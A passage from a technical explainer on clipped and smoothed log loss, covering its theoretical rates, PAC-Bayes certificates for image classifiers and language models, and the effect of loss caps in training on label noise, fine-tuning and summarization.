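Here d is the number of inputs, and β is roughly the number of derivatives that the true probabilities have as functions of the inputs. The index κ, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the true probabilities come near zero. The chance that a given class has a probability below t must be at most proportional to t^κ, which is always true for κ = 0. With two inputs and two derivatives, the risk falls like n^(−1/2) at κ = 0 and n^(−2/3) at κ = 1. Near-certain labels therefore slow learning under log loss, although they make it easier under zero-one loss, which depends only on which class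 gets the highest predicted probability.

The threshold B enters the bound only as a factor, because the average squared log ratio, after truncation, is at most about B times the truncated divergence when B is large. A model with a small risk therefore also has losses that vary little, and Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound for such losses. Setting B to a multiple of log n adds one more logarithmic factor. If the network can't output any probability below e^(−B), the truncation never takes effect, and Bos and Schmidt-Hieber obtain nearly the same rate for the ordinary divergence, so the guarantee covers the full excess loss.

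For two classes, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2024), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, bound the full excess loss without truncating the risk, assuming only that the true probability is a smooth function of the input. Earlier proofs needed a bounded target, but the ideal score is infinite wherever the label is certain. Zhang and colleagues use an inequality that does not require the target's explicit form. They obtain a rate of n^(−β/(β+d)) up to logarithmic factors and prove that it is the best possible apart from those factors. The exponent is the same as Bos and Schmidt-Hieber's at κ = 0.

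### Forecasting in sequence

A floor can also slow learning when the data arrive one at a time. In each round of *sequential probability assignment*, a forecaster sees some context, such as a parcel's route, gives a probability for a yes-or-no outcome, and then learns the outcome. The aim is again low regret, which here is the forecaster's total log loss minus that of the best expert in some class. The outcomes are not assumed to come from any distribution, and an adversary may choose them.

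With K experts, the forecaster can bound its regret even when the loss is unbounded. It can average the experts' predictions, weighting each expert by the probability it gave to the outcomes so far. This average gives the whole sequence at least 1/K of the probability that any one expert gave it, so the regret is at most log K.

For an infinite class of experts, the forecaster needs a finite list of stand-ins, chosen so that every expert's predictions stay within γ of some stand-in's. In rich classes, the logarithm of the list's length grows like γ^(−p). For experts whose predictions change gradually with the context, p is the number of inputs. Under log loss, a small gap between probabilities can matter a lot near zero. If an expert predicts 0.02, its stand-in predicts 0.01, and the event happens, the stand-in loses 0.69 nats more than the expert, and if the stand-in predicts 0, its loss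 is infinite.

Earlier work therefore restricted all predictions to the range from δ to 1 − δ. Within that range, a change in the probability changes the log loss by at most 1/δ times as much. The restriction adds an error of about nδ over n rounds, so reducing δ lowers this error but makes the loss steeper. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, show that balancing these two effects gives needlessly weak bounds whenever p is above 1. They prove that a regret of order n^(p/(p+1)) is achievable without the restriction.

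| p | Regret bound with restricted range | Regret bound without it | Average regret per round at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) | 0.001 in both cases |
| 2 | n^(3/4) | n^(2/3) | 0.032 and 0.010 |
| 3 | n^(5/6) | n^(3/4) | 0.100 and 0.032 |
| 5 | n^(9/10) | n^(5/6) | 0.251 and 0.100 |

*Constants and logarithmic factors omitted.*

At p = 3, halving the average regret takes 64 times as many rounds under the old bound and 16 times as many under the new one.

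The proof uses *self-concordance*, a property that ties a function's steepness to its curvature. At a predicted probability x, the log loss has slope 1/x and curvature 1/x², so it is steep only where it is also strongly curved, and the curvature offsets the harm from the steepness. The regret is then at most 4nγ plus about three times the logarithm of the list's length, for any γ. Setting γ to n^(−1/(p+1)) balances the two terms. For experts that change gradually with the context, no method can improve on the resulting rate, though some other classes with the same p allow less regret. The proof shows that a good forecaster exists but doesn't describe one.

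Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm*, give an explicit forecaster with the same rate, and it does keep its probabilities away from zero. They replace each stand-in's prediction g with

(g + γ)/(1 + 2γ),

which is prediction smoothing for two outcomes with α = 2γ/(1 + 2γ). An expert within γ of the stand-in gives the event a probability of at most g + γ, which is 1 + 2γ times the smoothed prediction. The same holds for the event not happening. The smoothed stand-in therefore loses at most log(1 + 2γ) more than the expert, which is less than 2γ, in every round and however close to zero the probabilities are. In the example above, with γ = 0.01, smoothing raises the stand-in's 0.01 to 0.0196, and its extra loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02 nats. Clipping at 0.01 would have left the prediction, and the 0.69, as they were.

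The earlier difficulty thus came from the hard cutoff, as Wu and colleagues argue. With a cutoff at δ, the stand-ins must be within about δ² of the experts to keep the extra loss per round near δ, whereas with smoothing they only need to be within about δ. For a class with d adjustable parameters, the logarithm of the list's length is about d·log(1/γ), where γ is the allowed distance between stand-ins and experts, so changing γ from δ to δ² doubles it. This matches the bounds Wu and colleagues report, 2d·log(n/d) for the hard cutoff and d·log(n/d) for smoothing.

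The explicit forecaster is impractical for rich classes. With p = 3 and a million rounds, γ is about 0.03, and the list would have around e^30,000 stand-ins. The forecaster's probabilities would also never fall below about 3%. If two in 100,000 parcels on some route get lost, it would overstate the risk more than a thousandfold on every delivery. This would add only 0.03 nats of loss per delivery, which is within the regret bound.

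## What have certificates on bounded log loss shown for neural networks?

To obtain certificates, researchers have clipped the log loss of image classifiers and smoothed the predictions of language models. Some of the certificates are close to the test loss. But the certified model often differs from the one people would use, and several certificates for language models cover new words in contexts from the training data, not new documents.

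### Image classifiers with a probability floor

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained networks on the standard image collections MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes). Their certificates cover a randomized predictor that draws fresh weights from a Gaussian distribution for every image. They centred the *prior*, a distribution fixed in advance, either on random weights or on a network trained on part of the data. In the second case, they computed the certificate on the remaining images.

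Their probability floor of 10⁻⁵ worked well in training, while floors above 0.01 distorted the loss. To certify the clipped and rescaled loss, they used a PAC-Bayes bound that is sharper than Hoeffding's inequality when losses are small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

kl(empirical risk, risk) ≤ K, where K = (D + log(2√n/δ))/n.

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained distribution from the prior, and kl(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the same divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The certificate is the largest risk that satisfies the inequality. Computing the empirical risk exactly would require averaging over all possible weights, so they drew 150,000 networks and allowed for sampling error. The final certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

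| Network | Prior | Log loss: certificate | Log loss: test | Error rate: certificate | Error rate: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random | 2.34 | 0.31 | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | learnt on 50% of the data | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | learnt on 50% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learnt on 70% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 18.1% | 14.6% |

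*Log losses converted to nats from the published values, which are fractions of the maximum, 11.5 nats.*

The published log-loss certificate in the second row is 0.0146, which looks smaller than the error certificate of 0.0279 only because of the rescaling. A Hoeffding-type bound with the same data and K would have given about 0.034.

A rescaled certificate can also look small while guaranteeing nothing better than random guessing. Guessing uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of 2.30 nats, or 0.2 on the rescaled scale. The certificate in the first row is 0.2033, slightly worse than guessing, although the same network's error certificate of 31.6% is far better than the 90% error of guessing. The rescaled loss of guessing also depends on the floor. It would be 0.25 with the floor of 10⁻⁴ used in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo work mentioned earlier, so rescaled values from papers with different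 floors are not comparable.

Lowering the floor to 10⁻¹⁰ would double the maximum loss to 23 nats, but if the observed average stayed the same, the certificate in the second row would rise only from 0.17 to about 0.20 nats. The bound is much less sensitive to the maximum loss when typical losses are far below the maximum.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the error certificate to choose training settings such as the learning rate. As with choosing a threshold, picking the lowest of many certificates requires a correction. They note that for C combinations of settings, the correction adds at most log(C)/30,000 to K on MNIST. With a thousand combinations, the published value of 0.0146 would become about 0.015, so the correction is minor here.

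The goals of a good certificate and high accuracy can conflict. Giving the divergence less weight in training lowered the convolutional network's test error on MNIST from 1.04% to 1.01% but raised its error certificate from 1.6% to 3.0%.

Someone classifying digits would probably use a single network with the average weights, which had a test error of 1.9%, compared with 2.0% for the randomized predictor in the second row. The certificate does not cover that single network. Even for the randomized predictor, the log-loss certificate covers only the clipped loss.

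### Learnt priors and held-out data

The most impressive certificates use learnt priors, but García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, object that on CIFAR-10 this approach amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets. The trained distribution hardly moves from the prior, so almost all the learning happens before the step that the theorem covers.

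The CIFAR-10 numbers support them. The network at the centre of the 15-layer prior already had a test error of 14.9%, and further training reduced it by only about 0.3 percentage points. That network did not depend on the 15,000 images kept for the certificate, so Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model applies to it. If its error on those images were also 14.9%, the certificate would be 14.9% + 1.1% = 16.0%. This is tighter than the published 18.1%, and it covers an ordinary network with fixed weights.

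García-Pérez and colleagues therefore used only random priors. They proved a new explicit form of the bound,

risk ≤ r + K + √(2rK), where r is the empirical risk.

An earlier version had 2K in place of K. The final certificates still come from solving the kl inequality numerically, so the new formula does not tighten the certificate of a given network. It helps as a training objective because it penalizes movement away from the prior less heavily. On MNIST, the trained distribution moved about twice as far from the prior as it did under the older objective, and the network fitted the data better. The error certificate fell from 42.5% to 33.5%. The rescaled log-loss certificate fell only from 0.171 to 0.167, and a second method that differentiates the kl bound directly reached 0.165. The paper does not state its probability floor, so these values cannot be converted to nats. With a floor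 of 10⁻⁵, 0.165 would be 1.90 nats.

Training for the error rate and adjusting the weight on the divergence lowered the error certificate to 31.5% with all three objectives. This equals the 2021 result in the first row of the table, which came from a network of the same size, so the improvement on MNIST is only over the paper's own baseline.

On CIFAR-10 they certified error rates of about 74% to 76% for networks with four or five layers, where random guessing would give 90%. They describe these as the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, which is true only if one excludes bounds that use learnt priors. For larger networks the certificates were vacuous and the divergence was zero, so training had not moved the posterior away from the prior. They attribute this to a divergence penalty that grows with the number of weights, even when most weights make little difference.

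### Language models and whole documents

Language models have far more weights than these classifiers, so a certificate computed from training data has to rely on compression. Lotfi and colleagues published certificates for whole documents and later for individual tokens, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal published others based on models' internal features. All the certificates in the table apply to smoothed predictions.

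| Certified model | Certificate (bits per token) | Uniform guessing | Risk is an average over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, retrained in compressed form | 12.12 | 15.62 | new documents |
| GPT-2 small, quantized | 7.61 | 15.62 | next tokens in sampled contexts |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 | next tokens in sampled contexts |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | 6.14 | 14.97 | next tokens in sampled contexts |
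| GPT-2 small, certified through its features | 14.84 | 15.62 | new 32-token passages |
| Gemma-2B, certified through its features | 13.60 | 17.97 | new 32-token passages |

In their document-level work, Lotfi and colleagues define the loss on a document as its average log loss per token, so a short document counts as much as a long one. The certificate bounds the expected loss on a new document from the same source. To make the bound informative, they trained GPT-2 small from scratch with its 124 million weights determined by a much shorter list of numbers, and only that list counts towards the model's compressed size. Each trained weight matrix equals its random starting values plus the product of two thin matrices, and a fixed random projection generates those thin matrices from the list.

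The certificate of 12.12 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 4,500, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The compressed model's loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, or about 1 in 1,500, so the certificate was only 1.6 bits too high. But the model is weak, and its text is often ungrammatical. GPT-2 small trained in the usual way had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, or about 1 in 20, but its certificate was 70.76 bits. That certificate is useless, because smoothing any model all the way to the uniform distribution gives 15.62 bits.

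Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better certificates, but their evidence is weak. Their five models, with 124 to 849 million weights, have certificates between 11.95 and 12.12 bits, and the largest model's isn't the best. They tuned the smallest model most carefully, though, so the larger ones might have improved with the same effort.

### Individual tokens as data

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, and a larger sample reduces the penalty for a model's size. But the tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. In their token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues use Azuma's inequality instead. For each token, they take the expected loss given all the tokens before it and subtract the observed loss. This difference averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, so the argument behind Hoeffding's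 inequality still works one token at a time.

The drawback is that the theorem bounds a different kind of risk, the expected loss when someone redraws each next token but keeps the preceding text. If the sampled text contains a news report that begins "The minister resigned after", the risk covers other ways that sentence might continue, but not reports about other events. A kind of document missing from the sample has no weight in the risk.

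The amount of smoothing can also vary by token. A small addition to the network sets a weight α for each token from the preceding text, and the constant Δ in the bound becomes the root mean square of the per-token widths of the loss range. More smoothing narrows this range but raises the loss most when the model is confident and right. Varying α allows heavier smoothing where the model is uncertain, which noticeably lowered the certificates.

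With 9 billion tokens in the sample, heavy compression was no longer worthwhile. Rounding the weights of the publicly available GPT-2 small was enough to certify 7.61 bits, and the rounded model still writes fluent text. To show that this figure reflects more than simple word statistics, Lotfi and colleagues also computed certificates for Markov chains, which predict the next token from how often it followed the last few.

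| Preceding tokens visible | Markov chain | GPT-2 small, quantized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

*Certificates in bits per token.*

Counting works slightly better with very short contexts, but its tables soon become too large. With at least two tokens of context, GPT-2 small has a better certificate than any of the chains. But most of its advantage comes from the last four tokens, since the thousand before them lower the certificate by only 0.3 bits.

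The sample for the LLaMA models was a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 has a worse certificate than the 7-billion one, 6.14 bits against 4.28, even though larger models generally fit the sample better. (The paper's summary table lists 6.39 for the larger model, but the error rates beside it match those of the chat version in the full results.) By a rough calculation, the penalty for size at 2 bits per weight and a smoothing weight of 10% is about 1.2 bits for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger, and this difference outweighs the better fit. The certificates of the public GPT-2 models also worsen with size, from 7.61 bits at 124 million weights to 10.47 at 774 million. Coarser rounding improves LLaMA2-7B's certificate from 4.49 bits at 4 bits per weight to 4.28 at 2, even though it changes the model more. A developer who chose models by these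 certificates would often choose the weaker one.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the token-level risk is still meaningful because most contexts have many plausible continuations. They estimated this risk for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to generate new next tokens, and found correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity on other tasks. This is weak support because larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, so almost any quality measure would correlate strongly across four of them.

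The restriction to existing contexts suits antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and use a model to suggest which amino acids to change. A model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, had a certificate of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing uniformly among its 29 tokens.

These certificates are the closest to models in actual use, because 2-bit LLaMA models are publicly available. However, the certified version includes smoothing, which a user would normally leave out. The chat version of LLaMA2-7B has a certificate of 4.54 bits, but it covers predicting general text and code rather than the conversations people use the model for.

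### Models trained with a fixed ratio of data to size

Finzi and colleagues studied how the certificate changes when the training data grow along with the model. They used the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They took each model at the point where it had been trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The risk they bound also covers only next tokens in training contexts, and the certified models are smoothed and quantized.

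With this ratio fixed, the complexity per token, C, hardly changes with model size. Their sharper inequality matters because C is about 1/9 in their example. If the maximum loss is 13.1 nats, Azuma's inequality gives a penalty of about 3.1 nats, and theirs gives about 1.5. For 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, they list these typical contributions to the gap between the certificate and the training loss:

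| Source of the gap | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Quantization | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the certificate would be about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing. The paper calls its smoothing term pessimistic, and keeping the exact expression would lower that term to 0.36.

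This example is somewhat more favourable than their experiments, which used 4 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the first two terms rise to 1.50 and 0.53 nats. The example also sets the measure of variation to 0.1, while the curve they fitted to the Pythia models levels off at 0.27. With the fitted value for a model of 7 billion weights, the gap is about 2.1 nats before quantization.

In the experiments, the certificates improved with scale. The improvement came from a lower training loss, less variation in the loss and smaller quantization errors, while the two largest terms stayed the same. The results leave out the largest Pythia model because it did not quantize properly.

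Finzi and colleagues suspect that the complexity also falls with scale and that counting bits per weight misses this. The information in a model can instead be estimated with a thought experiment in which a sender transmits the training text token by token while the receiver trains an identical copy of the model on the tokens received so far. Each token takes as many bits as the current model's log loss on it, and at the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits the finished model would need for the same text leaves the estimate. If the loss during training averages 0.3 nats above its final value, the estimate is 0.3 nats per token.

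For the Pythia models, this estimate grows only like the square root of the number of weights, so the complexity per token shrinks. It gives worse certificates than 4-bit rounding at these sizes, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to give better ones at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because a more efficient code might need fewer bits for the text once the model is known, and the model would then contain more information than estimated. A number calculated this way is therefore evidence about how models generalize, not a certificate with a known failure probability.

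### Certificates from internal features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep the model's weights fixed. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates the model's activity at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They record which features ever become active on one part of the text and evaluate the certificate on another. The 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small consist mainly of four parts: about 7.4 for the average loss with the approximation in place, about 0.2 for the difference from the original model's loss, about 0.2 as an allowance for features outside the recorded set, and about 7.0 for the complexity penalty.

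The complexity penalty accounts for every way of choosing that many features from the dictionary, and it is larger than necessary. The recorded set contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so choosing it is equivalent to choosing which 177 to leave out. Applying the same counting formula to those 177 lowers the penalty from 7.0 bits to 1.4 and the certificate from 14.84 to about 9.3. The same change lowers Gemma-2B's certificate from 13.60 to about 9.3. The theorem doesn't require this penalty at all, because the features are recorded on separate text and the set is already fixed when the evaluation begins.

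The plain Hoeffding bound, which the paper acknowledges is tighter, adds only about 0.08 bits with the paper's 70,000 passages. It would give the same smoothed GPT-2 small a certificate below 8 bits.

The risk here covers new passages, but each has only 32 tokens, so the model never has much context. The smoothing weight is 0.5, which can add one bit to the loss on a confident, correct prediction. Sampling text from the certified mixture would draw half the tokens, on average, at random from the vocabulary.

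### A certificate for a usable model

A developer who has a finished language model and some documents it wasn't trained on can get a much better certificate than any of these. Suppose the uncompressed GPT-2 small has an average loss of 4.35 bits per token on 10,000 such documents. The developer smooths the model with α = 10⁻⁶, which caps its loss at 35.5 bits per token. Hoeffding's inequality then adds a penalty of 0.43 bits at 95% confidence, so the certificate is 4.79 bits per token.

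That certificate covers the mixture's entire log loss, averaged over new documents. The developer can also deploy the mixture, since only about one in a million of its tokens is random. The published certificates need heavy smoothing only because of their penalty for model size.

Lotfi, Finzi and their co-authors published certificates to explain why models with billions of weights predict new text well when they could have memorized their training data. A test on held-out documents confirms that the models predict well but doesn't explain why.

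## What does training on a capped loss do to the largest losses?

A cap in the training objective changes the model, whereas a cap used only to evaluate a finished model changes just the reported number. The model changes because lowering a loss doesn't improve the capped objective while that loss stays above the cap. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used their clipped log loss for both training and evaluation.

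### No pull from above the cap

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model in the direction that lowers the average training loss fastest. Each example contributes the gradient of its own loss to that direction. For the capped loss min(ℓ, τ), this is the ordinary gradient when ℓ is below τ and zero when ℓ is above it. The loss on an example above the cap can still fall, but only as a side effect of changes that lower the loss on other examples. Setting losses above τ to zero instead of capping them gives the same gradients on both sides of the threshold, so gradient descent makes the same changes to the model in either case.

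In *Relaxed Clipping*, Yu, Yang and colleagues describe capping as a way of weighting examples. With a cap of 1, the capped loss is the smallest value of wℓ + 1 − w over weights w between 0 and 1, where ℓ is the uncapped loss. The weight that gives this minimum is 1 if the loss is below the cap and 0 if it is above. One way to train on a capped loss is therefore to drop the examples above the cap, refit the model to the rest, and repeat. Yu and colleagues warn that this procedure gets stuck in poor solutions.

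Suppose six parcels take 20 hours and four take 100, and a model must predict one number for all ten. With errors capped at 10 hours, predicting 20 gives an average loss of 4 and predicting 100 gives 6. But a model that starts at 100 and is trained in small steps stays there, because a small change increases the loss on the four slow parcels and leaves the loss on the six fast ones at the cap. Without the cap, training would lower the prediction to 20, because each step down would reduce the error on six parcels and increase it on only four.

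Prediction smoothing can have nearly the same effect. With a smoothing weight of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on a token with probability 10⁻⁸ has a gradient with respect to that token's score that is about 0.4% as large as under ordinary log loss.

### Choosing the worse model

A cap also affects the choice between trained models. Suppose 1% of the company's deliveries go to an island and arrive about 200 hours later than the others, because the ferry rarely runs. Model A has learned this delay and is wrong by 2 hours on every delivery. Model B has not learned it, and is wrong by 1 hour on mainland deliveries and by 200 hours on island ones.

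| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2.00 | 2.99 |
| Capped risk, τ = 10 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Risk if B's island errors were 2,000 hours | 2.00 | 20.99 |
| Capped risk in that case | 2.00 | 1.09 |

Minimizing the capped risk selects B, and would do so no matter how late the island parcels were. In general, the model with the lowest capped risk can have a higher true risk than the best model, by at most the difference between their removed tails. Here B's removed tail is 1.90 and the other model's is 0, so B has the higher true risk even though its capped risk is 0.91 lower.

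Now suppose the ferry runs daily and the island depot's scanner had the wrong date. The parcels actually arrived within an hour of B's predictions, and A has learned to reproduce the scanner's mistake. A's real error on island deliveries is about 200 hours, so its average error is about 4 hours, compared with 1 hour for B. In this case, training on the capped loss selects the better model. The recorded losses are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

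### When the largest losses are mistakes

Robust statistics developed largely to deal with cases like the faulty scanner. If a model predicts one number for 100 deliveries and minimizes squared error, a single typing error of 10,000 hours moves its prediction by 100 hours. A bounded loss limits the influence of such an error, but Yu and colleagues note that one data point can dominate the result under any convex loss. Convex losses include squared error and the usual log loss on a linear model's scores.

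In classification data, the most common mistake is a wrong label. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "truck", a good classifier gives "truck" a tiny probability, so its log loss on that photograph is huge. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) attributes classifiers' tendency to memorize such labels to log loss, because its gradient with respect to the predicted probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

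The simplest bounded alternative is the loss 1 − p, where p is the probability of the recorded label. Over K possible labels, these losses always add up to K − 1. Suppose a fraction η of the labels is wrong, with every wrong label equally likely. The expected loss on the noisy labels is then

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (expected loss on the correct labels) + η.

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the noisy loss is 0.56 times the clean loss plus 0.4, so the noise doesn't change which model has the lowest risk. Log loss lacks this property because its sum over the labels depends on the prediction.

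*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proposes a compromise, the *partly Huberised* loss, which equals the log loss when p is above a threshold and continues as a straight line in p below it. We can compare such losses by how strongly an example pushes up the classifier's score for the recorded label. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a loss f(p), this push is −f′(p)·p·(1 − p).

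| Probability of the recorded label | Log loss | Log loss capped at p = 0.1 | Partly Huberised below p = 0.1 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Researchers usually test these losses by corrupting the training labels in an image dataset and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Menon and colleagues corrupted 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels and got 61.4% accuracy with log loss and 83.6% with the partly Huberised loss. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the size of the model's scores, which also caps the log loss. This *logit clipping* raised accuracy from 70.9% to 84.4% with half the labels corrupted.

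In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, Hu and Ma (2026) compared many losses side by side and found less benefit from logit clipping. Their own two losses are bounded and combine a term for the recorded label with comparisons between that label and every other label.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10, 40% corrupted | CIFAR-100, 40% corrupted | CIFAR-10, worst human labels | Clothing1M |
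|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 90.4 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 61.8 | 68.0 |
| Log loss with logit clipping | 90.0 | 70.0 | 37.9 | 70.0 | – |
| Generalized cross-entropy, a bounded loss from 2018 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 57.5 | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Better of the two 2026 losses | 91.6 | 87.6 | 64.6 | 82.0 | 70.0 |

*Test accuracy in percent.*

The gain is only 2 percentage points on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. Hu and Ma also found that accuracy under some robust losses stalls or falls late in training, as the network gradually fits the wrong labels.

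A threshold that suits the start of training may not suit the end. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the threshold at every step. It fits two bell curves to the current log losses, assumes that the group with lower losses has the correct labels, and sets the threshold to limit the influence of the other group. Across five kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 74.0%, against 60.4% with a fixed threshold, but with half the labels corrupted at random, the gain was only 0.6 percentage points.

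These experiments are good evidence that bounded losses help when many labels are wrong. But the researchers usually added the errors themselves, so they knew that many of the large losses were mistakes. Accuracy also counts every wrong answer equally, so it can't show whether the worst losses grew. *Error Norm Truncation* (2023) reports an uncapped measure, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss. Training GPT-2 Large from scratch with either of two truncation methods lowered its perplexity on validation text by more than one point. Ignoring some high-loss data can therefore reduce even the uncapped average loss.

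### When most examples start above the cap

An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the labels, so the recorded label starts near 0.1 with ten classes and near 0.001 with 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the last row of the table of pushes describes nearly the whole training set. A flat cap at p = 0.1 would then stop learning entirely, and the loss 1 − p would make the pushes about a thousand times weaker than under log loss.

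In *Noise-Robust Loss Functions*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023) found that networks trained on bounded losses can be much less accurate than networks trained on log loss. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, a network trained on the bounded loss 2(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives the labelled class, reached 6.8% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for log loss. On WebVision, a collection of web images in 1,000 classes, networks trained on three bounded losses that had worked on smaller problems reached between 1.0% and 13.3%, compared with 62.6% for log loss.

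Their repair adds a constant to the recorded label's score during training. With 1,000 classes the constant is 5.2, which raises the label's starting probability from about 0.001 to about 0.15, where the bounded loss is steep enough for the model to learn. Training with the loss based on 1 − p reached 62.7% when the constant was reduced as training went on. Another bounded loss, with its settings recalculated for 1,000 classes, reached 64.9%. The failure was therefore avoidable, but Staats and colleagues recognize that a bounded loss may treat legitimate examples as outliers and leave them without a gradient.

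### When the largest losses are the lesson

If the island's ferry really does run rarely, the model has the most to learn from island deliveries. But their losses start far above the cap, so they have no effect on training. The same problem arises with a medical model that has rarely seen a dangerous drug reaction, or with any rare event that a clipped score already encourages forecasters to call impossible.

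Fine-tuning language models provides evidence for both sides. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on example answers, usually with log loss on every token. Li and colleagues tried ignoring each token whose current probability was below 0.2, which gives the same gradient as capping the log loss at 1.6 nats. They also tried the loss 1 − p, which has little effect on the model when the token's probability p is low.

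Both changes helped on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, averaged 22.7% on five tests after fine-tuning with log loss and 38.2% after fine-tuning that ignored the unlikely tokens. Log loss did better on puzzles in an unusual text format that the models had probably never seen. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, solved 35.2% of them after training with log loss and none after training with 1 − p. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions.

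Before fine-tuning, the average probability of the training tokens was 0.81 for the mathematics model, about 0.5 for the medical data and about 0.01 for the puzzles. Unlikely tokens were mostly unhelpful for a model that was already good at the subject, but they included nearly all the useful tokens for a model that wasn't. Li and colleagues call the unlikely mathematics tokens noise. Their experiments show that training on these tokens hurt performance, but not that the tokens were wrong. Some may have come from valid steps worded in a way the model was unlikely to produce. *PriFT* (2026) lists several methods that nevertheless favour tokens that are already likely under the model, including DFT, TALR and ProFit.

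For summaries, researchers have checked more directly whether a large loss indicates a bad record. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) proposed removing examples with high log loss during training, because a few invalid reference texts can change a model's behaviour substantially. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the idea on five datasets. They called a reference summary non-factual if it contained a name, number or similar detail missing from the source text.

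Before fine-tuning, factual and non-factual references had almost the same average loss. On the medical dataset Cochrane, the non-factual ones had a slightly lower loss, 8.4 against 9.1. After one pass through the data, the non-factual references had higher losses on average, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. Truncation still cut the share of summaries with unsupported details from 69.3% to 42.7% on Cochrane, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. A method can improve a model on average while discarding many good records and keeping many bad ones.

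### Checking the records above the cap

Checking the records whose losses exceed the cap is a direct way to find out which are false. In the parcel example, these are 1% of 10,000 deliveries, so an employee could compare all 100 with ferry timetables or customers' signatures. The company could then correct the false records and keep the true ones in training at full weight. Which losses exceed the cap depends on the model, so someone should repeat the check when training ends.

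If there are too many records to check individually, the company can check a random sample. Even if most of the sampled records are wrong, that doesn't justify ignoring the rest, because the few genuine ones may account for most of the harm. A pattern in the large losses doesn't prove that they are genuine either, because an infrequent ferry and a faulty scanner both produce large losses concentrated on one island.

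Flores and Cohan also used software to find unsupported details in the records, then deleted the sentences that contained them. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share of generated summaries with unsupported details fell from 68.1% to 32.0% with this method and to 58.8% with loss truncation. The method did better than truncation on four of the five datasets, though by much less on the other three. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the same kind of software also scored the results.

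A company can also train one model with the cap and one without, then compare their uncapped losses on a test set of verified records. Unlike accuracy, this comparison measures how severe the errors are. The test set must contain enough of the rare cases to reveal a difference.

### Compromises

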